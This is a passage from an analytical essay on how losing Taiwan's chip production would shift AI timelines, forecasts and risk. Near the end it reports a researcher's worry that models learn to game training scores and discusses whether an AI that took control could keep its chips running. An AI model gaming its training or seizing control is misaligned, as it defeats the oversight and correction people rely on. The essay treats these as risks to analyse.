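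The physical work limits how much time AI could save. Suppose a rebuild takes four years, with three spent on construction, waiting for machines and moving wafers through the line, and one on analysis and decisions. If AI made the analysis and decisions ten times as fast, the rebuild would take 3.1 years. AI could save more time if better analysis also meant fewer test runs, which is plausible but untested. It could do little to shorten the months Zeiss needs to polish a mirror, at least until robots could do much more of the work.

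### When power and data centres are damaged too

Most of these results assume that the data centres, the grid and the AI companies survive, which is realistic only after a regional loss. A nuclear war with Russia would hit the United States, which has most of the compute stock. Even undamaged accelerators would compete with other uses for electricity. The stock needed 10 gigawatts in January 2026, enough to supply nearly seven million people at the current American rate of use per person.

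Researchers would probably have more urgent work than improving AI, so algorithmic progress might stop. Effective compute would then shrink as chips failed. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 1.5% would still work after 40 years, the shortest time given earlier for regaining 2017-class accelerators if industry was lost on every continent. Chips kept switched off in dry storage might last longer, but nobody has tested that over decades.

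Running an existing model takes far less than keeping the whole industry going. A server with eight accelerators can run some good models and draws about 10 kilowatts, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply. Anyone can download and copy open-weight models, so copies would probably survive in many countries. The most capable models could be lost, because the companies that own them keep the files in their own data centres. A town with a working server could get advice on farming, medicine and basic electronics, but it would need people, machines and materials to make much use of advice on chipmaking.

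## What a break in chip supply would mean for AI timelines and risk

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, AI would probably keep improving on the surviving chips, but after two years it might be 12 to 17 months behind where it would otherwise have been. How much this should change someone's AI timelines (their forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability) depends on how likely such a break is and how soon they expect that capability. Whether the delay would make AI safer depends a good deal on what caused the break.

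### A forecast that counted wars

The most explicit attempt to include such breaks is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote in 2023 for a forecasting contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and listed ten things that would all have to happen for it to arrive by 2043.

| Step | Probability, if the other steps succeed |
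| --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |

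These probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Multiplying them works only if each is conditional on the other steps having gone well. This made a large difference for war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards perhaps a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war. They raised the chance of a severe war to 40% for a world on its way to transformative AGI, because rival countries would feel threatened. They then guessed that such a war had a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, and 40% × 75% gives the 30% chance of derailment.

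By these figures, the chance of avoiding war, pandemic and depression is about 60%. Ignoring all three would have raised the overall estimate only from 0.4% to 0.7%, because the five technical steps already bring it down to about 1%.

Some readers suspected double counting, since a war can cause a depression. If the three disasters always happened together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70%, the same as the chance of avoiding war alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and depressions of the past century looked fairly independent. Their reply is only partly convincing, because troop movements in the First World War helped spread the 1918 influenza.

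Another objection was that the forecast relied too much on TSMC. In 2023, Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Samsung had recently been making Nvidia's gaming chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they expected a delay of a few years and had never thought AGI impossible without TSMC. Nvidia would have to win capacity from Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs, and wait for new fabs. Intel's and Samsung's 2 nm chips have since shown that the critics were right about the technology. The reply still holds for production volume, and would apply even more strongly to packaging.

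AI progress since 2023 has cast much more doubt on the forecast's technical steps. Its cost estimate started from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Matching that would take roughly 50,000 to 500,000 H100s, so the world's compute stock in March 2026 would have equalled at most about 400 brains. Yet one server with eight accelerators can run a good model, and the best public models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The forecast allowed that AI might need 10,000 times less computing than a brain, and for work at a computer, the true figure looks close to that. The forecast's definition also requires cheap robots, so today's AI does not meet it.

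The 0.4% estimate now looks far too low, which makes the chance of a break matter more to the result. Someone who was certain that all five technical steps would succeed, but kept the other five probabilities, would get 38%. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI would come near the end of the 20 years if it came at all, and they advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to cut the chances of derailment substantially.

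### Timelines that leave war out

Few other forecasters have tried to account for war. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasts for usually assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. In one scenario it cites, China does not blockade the island until 2034, and does so only because the United States has sabotaged Chinese AI projects. But China has claimed Taiwan for decades, and its leader, Xi Jinping, is in his seventies and may want to settle that claim in his lifetime. China could act before either government gives much thought to advanced AI.

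The post concedes that leaving war out was reasonable when many forecasters expected AI to take off around 2027, because an unrelated war had little time to start first. It became less reasonable as some of them moved their dates into the 2030s.

Some forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its next update, the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

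In the same update, the group clarified that its forecasts don't account for war and assume that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". It admits that it had not made this clear before and that some of its forecasters had made different assumptions. It now thinks that a purely technical forecast is more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are. That is a sensible choice for a modeller, but anyone who quotes the result as the date when the AI will actually arrive is leaving out possible delays from wars, earthquakes and new laws.

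The group could fairly easily add a supply break, because its model already takes the growth of computing power as an input. The latest version also simulates the leading company's training runs, partly to estimate the effect of policies that would reduce the computing available for AI development. Losing Taiwan's chip production would also reduce it. The study by Whitfill and colleagues comes closest to calculating the effect of a supply break, but it models a slowdown caused by limits on spending.

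### The chance of a conflict over Taiwan

In July 2025, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a combined forecast of 30% by 2030. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a play-money betting market, stood at 32% in May 2026. The two forecasts are not really independent, since the Manifold market pays out according to a Metaculus question. Analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes gave a 7% chance of a large-scale invasion within six to twelve months, apparently in 2025.

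| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Severe war by 2042, if AGI is on its way | 40% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 20% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2030 | 30% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2035 | 41% |
| Janes | About 2025 | Large-scale invasion within 6 to 12 months | 7% |
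| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% |

American officials now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption purges have delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's election in 2028. The officials expect the danger to rise if the ruling party, which China regards as separatist, wins a fourth term. They spoke anonymously and gave no probabilities.

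Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, goes further and calls the countdown to 2027 a mirage. Warnings with dates have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several, including those of Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser. In both 2021 and 2023, he warned of an invasion within two years.

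An invasion forecast is also an imperfect measure of the risk to chip supply, because a blockade could stop exports without a full-scale invasion. Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026) reports that the American senator Tammy Duckworth thinks a blockade is the more likely move that year and suggests China could present it as a maritime safety measure. Large earthquakes add a little to the risk, while a very short war might leave most production intact. Metaculus's 41% by 2035 works out at about 5% a year, which seems a reasonable rough estimate for a serious break in chip supply, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

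### Adjusting a forecast

The simplest adjustment is

average delay = chance of a break before the AI arrives × delay if the break happens.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some level of capability at the end of 2028, two years away. At 5% a year, the chance of a break before then is about 10%. On average, a break would come halfway through those two years, with one year of progress still to go. If AI fell behind at the rate given above, the remaining year of progress would take two to three and a half years on the surviving chips, a delay of perhaps a year and a half. A 10% chance of an 18-month delay works out to an average delay of just under two months.

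Now suppose the forecaster expects the AI in 15 years. The chance of a break before then is 54%. The range given earlier for regaining the old growth rate with the help of many of Taiwan's engineers has a midpoint of six years. A shortage that long would leave AI three to four years behind.

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected arrival without a break | 2 years | 15 years |
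| Chance of a break first, at 5% a year | 10% | 54% |
| Delay if it happens | 1½ years | 3½ years |
| Average delay | Just under 2 months | 1.9 years |

A break matters less on a short timeline because there is less time for it to happen and less progress left for it to slow. The company that builds the AI might also have its chips already. If they were installed and it needed only one more training run, losing Taiwan's chip supply the day before would hardly affect it. If American officials are right that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, only one of the two years carries much risk, and the average delay falls to about two weeks.

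The long-timeline figure may be too high, because growth in computing power will probably slow in the 2030s anyway and more leading-edge chipmaking capacity should be outside Taiwan by then.

For the short timeline, the average hides two very different outcomes, since there is a 90% chance of no delay at all and a 10% chance of a long one. Adjusting the probability of reaching a particular date avoids this problem. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. At 5% a year, the chance of a break in those eight years is 34%. A delay of three and a half years would leave the AI's chance of arriving by January 2035 at what it would otherwise have been by mid-2031, or about 66%. The adjusted probability is therefore

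(66% × 80%) + (34% × 66%) ≈ 75%.

So including Taiwan lowers this forecast by about five percentage points. Someone who agrees that the approach of powerful AI makes war more likely should use a higher rate. At 10% a year, the average delay on the two-year timeline would be about three and a half months.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

A break in chip supply could reduce AI risk by giving researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems before more capable ones arrive, and governments more time to agree on rules. Researchers could do much of their work on existing models, which no one yet fully understands. But safety experiments also need AI chips, and a company short of them might cut those experiments before it cut the products that earn its revenue.

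#### A jump when supply returns

AI would be unlikely to leap ahead once new chips arrived, even if methods had kept improving during the shortage. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year for four years, each chip would become about 39 times as useful. But developers would be using the better methods on the surviving chips all along, so most of that gain would already be visible in their models. The recovery would add only the missing chips, at the rate fabs could make them.

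Even if a blockade left the fabs intact, recovery would be fairly gradual. Suppose the stock of accelerators had tripled to 100 in the year before the blockade. If a tenth fail each year, that growth required about 70 new accelerators. A year without deliveries would leave 90. A full year at the old rate of production would then bring the stock to about 151, a 1.7-fold rise, compared with the threefold rise before the blockade. If a war had destroyed the fabs, the stock would recover even more slowly.

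The worry is stronger for ideas that developers could not use during the shortage. Some methods help mainly in very large training runs, and others might need more chips to test than anyone could spare. A few years' worth of these ideas could improve AI within months of new chips arriving. The sudden improvement might surprise governments used to slow progress, even if AI remained less capable than it would have been without the break.

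#### Secrecy and racing

If a war broke the supply chain, the time gained might do little to reduce the risk from AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders decided during the fighting that AI could be decisive, the result would be secret government projects, little opportunity for safety research, and no coordination between the two countries. Outside researchers would find it harder to learn about dangerous behaviour in a secret model, and a military programme might accept risks that a company with customers would not.

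War could also slow both sides down so much that the race hardly mattered. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, allows for this possibility, and a commenter there adds that a halt in trade between China and the United States could cause an economic crisis that held back AI in both. That is plausible for a long war, but in a short one each government would still have most of its existing chips and a new reason to use them.

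An earthquake that destroyed the same fabs would not create an enemy. The United States, Japan, South Korea and perhaps China would all want production back, and they could agree to share scarce chips, though some governments might put themselves first, as they did with helium. The case that a delay would improve safety is therefore much stronger for an earthquake than for a war.

#### Who holds the surviving chips

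A break in chip supply would make existing accelerators more valuable and give more power to their owners, mostly five American companies. AI developers that rent their chips would depend on these companies' goodwill, and governments might take control of some data centres.

The effect on the balance between the United States and China is harder to predict. Both countries rely heavily on Taiwan, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the United States would almost certainly stop chip sales to China in a war. The United States would have TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel, while China would have SMIC, which is less advanced but would probably keep running. As an illustration, if the United States started with five times as many chips as China, and its supply shrank by 10% a year while China's grew by 40%, the two would be equal after about three and a half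 years.

Taiwan's chip output could also become part of a bargain. The post suggests that China might use pressure short of war to win looser export controls, or even access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American government that did not expect much from AI might concede these for little in return.

People disagree about whether a more equal balance would be dangerous. A second commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that a country with a clear lead can slow down without falling behind if it finds its AI has dangerous aims. If China and the United States had about the same amount of computing power, neither would have such a lead, and both might keep going. But a leader could instead use its lead to dominate everyone else, and evenly matched rivals have more reason to negotiate with each other.

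### Accidental delay and deliberate pacing

In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for a planned slowdown. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

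A rule restricting only the step in AI development that people think is dangerous would leave the rest of the economy alone. A break in chip supply would also hit phones, cars and hospital equipment, and a war over Taiwan could cost the world trillions of dollars. Governments could tighten or relax a rule as they learned more about the risk, but a shortage would last until the fabs were rebuilt.

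The accidental slowdown has two advantages, however. It would slow companies and countries that would have ignored or cheated on a rule. It would also leave less computing power in reserve than the plan by Larsen and Dean described earlier, under which companies would limit research on new capabilities but keep all their chips. If that agreement collapsed, they could move the chips back and have more than four times as much research computing almost at once.

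A break might even make a pacing agreement easier to enforce. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training would need to know where the accelerators were, which would be simpler if no new ones were arriving. Governments might agree to such inspections after an earthquake, but China and the United States seem unlikely to do so while at war with each other.

### Are today's chips enough for the danger?

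Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that companies reward models for high scores in training, and that the models are learning to game the scoring instead of learning to help people. Having fewer chips would not correct what such models had already learned, although more chips would make them more capable.

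If all chip production had stopped in December 2026, then at the same rate as before, AI would be roughly 18 to 26 months behind its old path by the end of 2029. It would be about as capable as it would otherwise have been between autumn 2027 and mid-2028. Dangerous systems due within about ten months of the break would therefore probably still arrive within Christiano's three years, while those due in 2029 would probably arrive later. If we assume, for lack of a better estimate, that the danger is spread evenly over the three years, a complete break would delay between half and three quarters of it until after that period.

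Developers would still have plenty of computing power for dangerous systems, because training a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 models would take only a tiny share of the existing chips. The chips that existed in March 2026 would also fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers, enough to run millions of copies of a capable model.

The surviving chips might not be enough for an AI to manage without people. An AI that took control during a shortage could not replace its failing accelerators until somebody rebuilt the fabs. If 10% of its chips failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years. This could make a takeover less attractive to an AI that planned ahead, but it offers little protection against one that acted recklessly or expected to rebuild the fabs with human labour.

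### Would a recovered civilisation handle AI better?

After a global catastrophe, the delay could last decades or centuries, and different people would be making the decisions by then. They might be more careful than people today, because they would know from their own history that a civilisation can collapse. They could also inherit today's research on AI safety and study it long before they had chips powerful enough to make it necessary.

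The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. The Second World War led governments to found the United Nations in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later and a nuclear arms race followed. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up to prevent another war, failed within 20 years.

Recovery could also produce worse governments. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that the world could have become rich and industrial without abolishing it. By the same reasoning, survivors might rebuild industry without democracy or a free press, or while divided into several armed states that had spent generations fighting over food. Such states would find it hard to agree on limits for AI.

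Rebuilders might also have less warning. About 75 years passed between the first electronic computers and the first large language models, which gave people time to get used to computers and start thinking about the risks. Rebuilders would have the recipes for AI before they had the chips. With the methods of 2020, training GPT-3 in a few months would take about a thousand of Nvidia's 2017 accelerators. If the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han found applied in full and the recipes and data survived, about 23 would be enough. A rebuilt industry could therefore go from its first decent accelerators to a language model within a year.

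How far civilisation fell would probably matter more than any of this. After a nuclear war that spared East Asia and most of Europe, usable accelerators might return in two to ten years, and many of the people in charge would remember both the war and today's warnings about AI. If civilisation fell back to farming, the warnings would be centuries old by the time people rebuilt the chips, and those people might read them as history or never find them.
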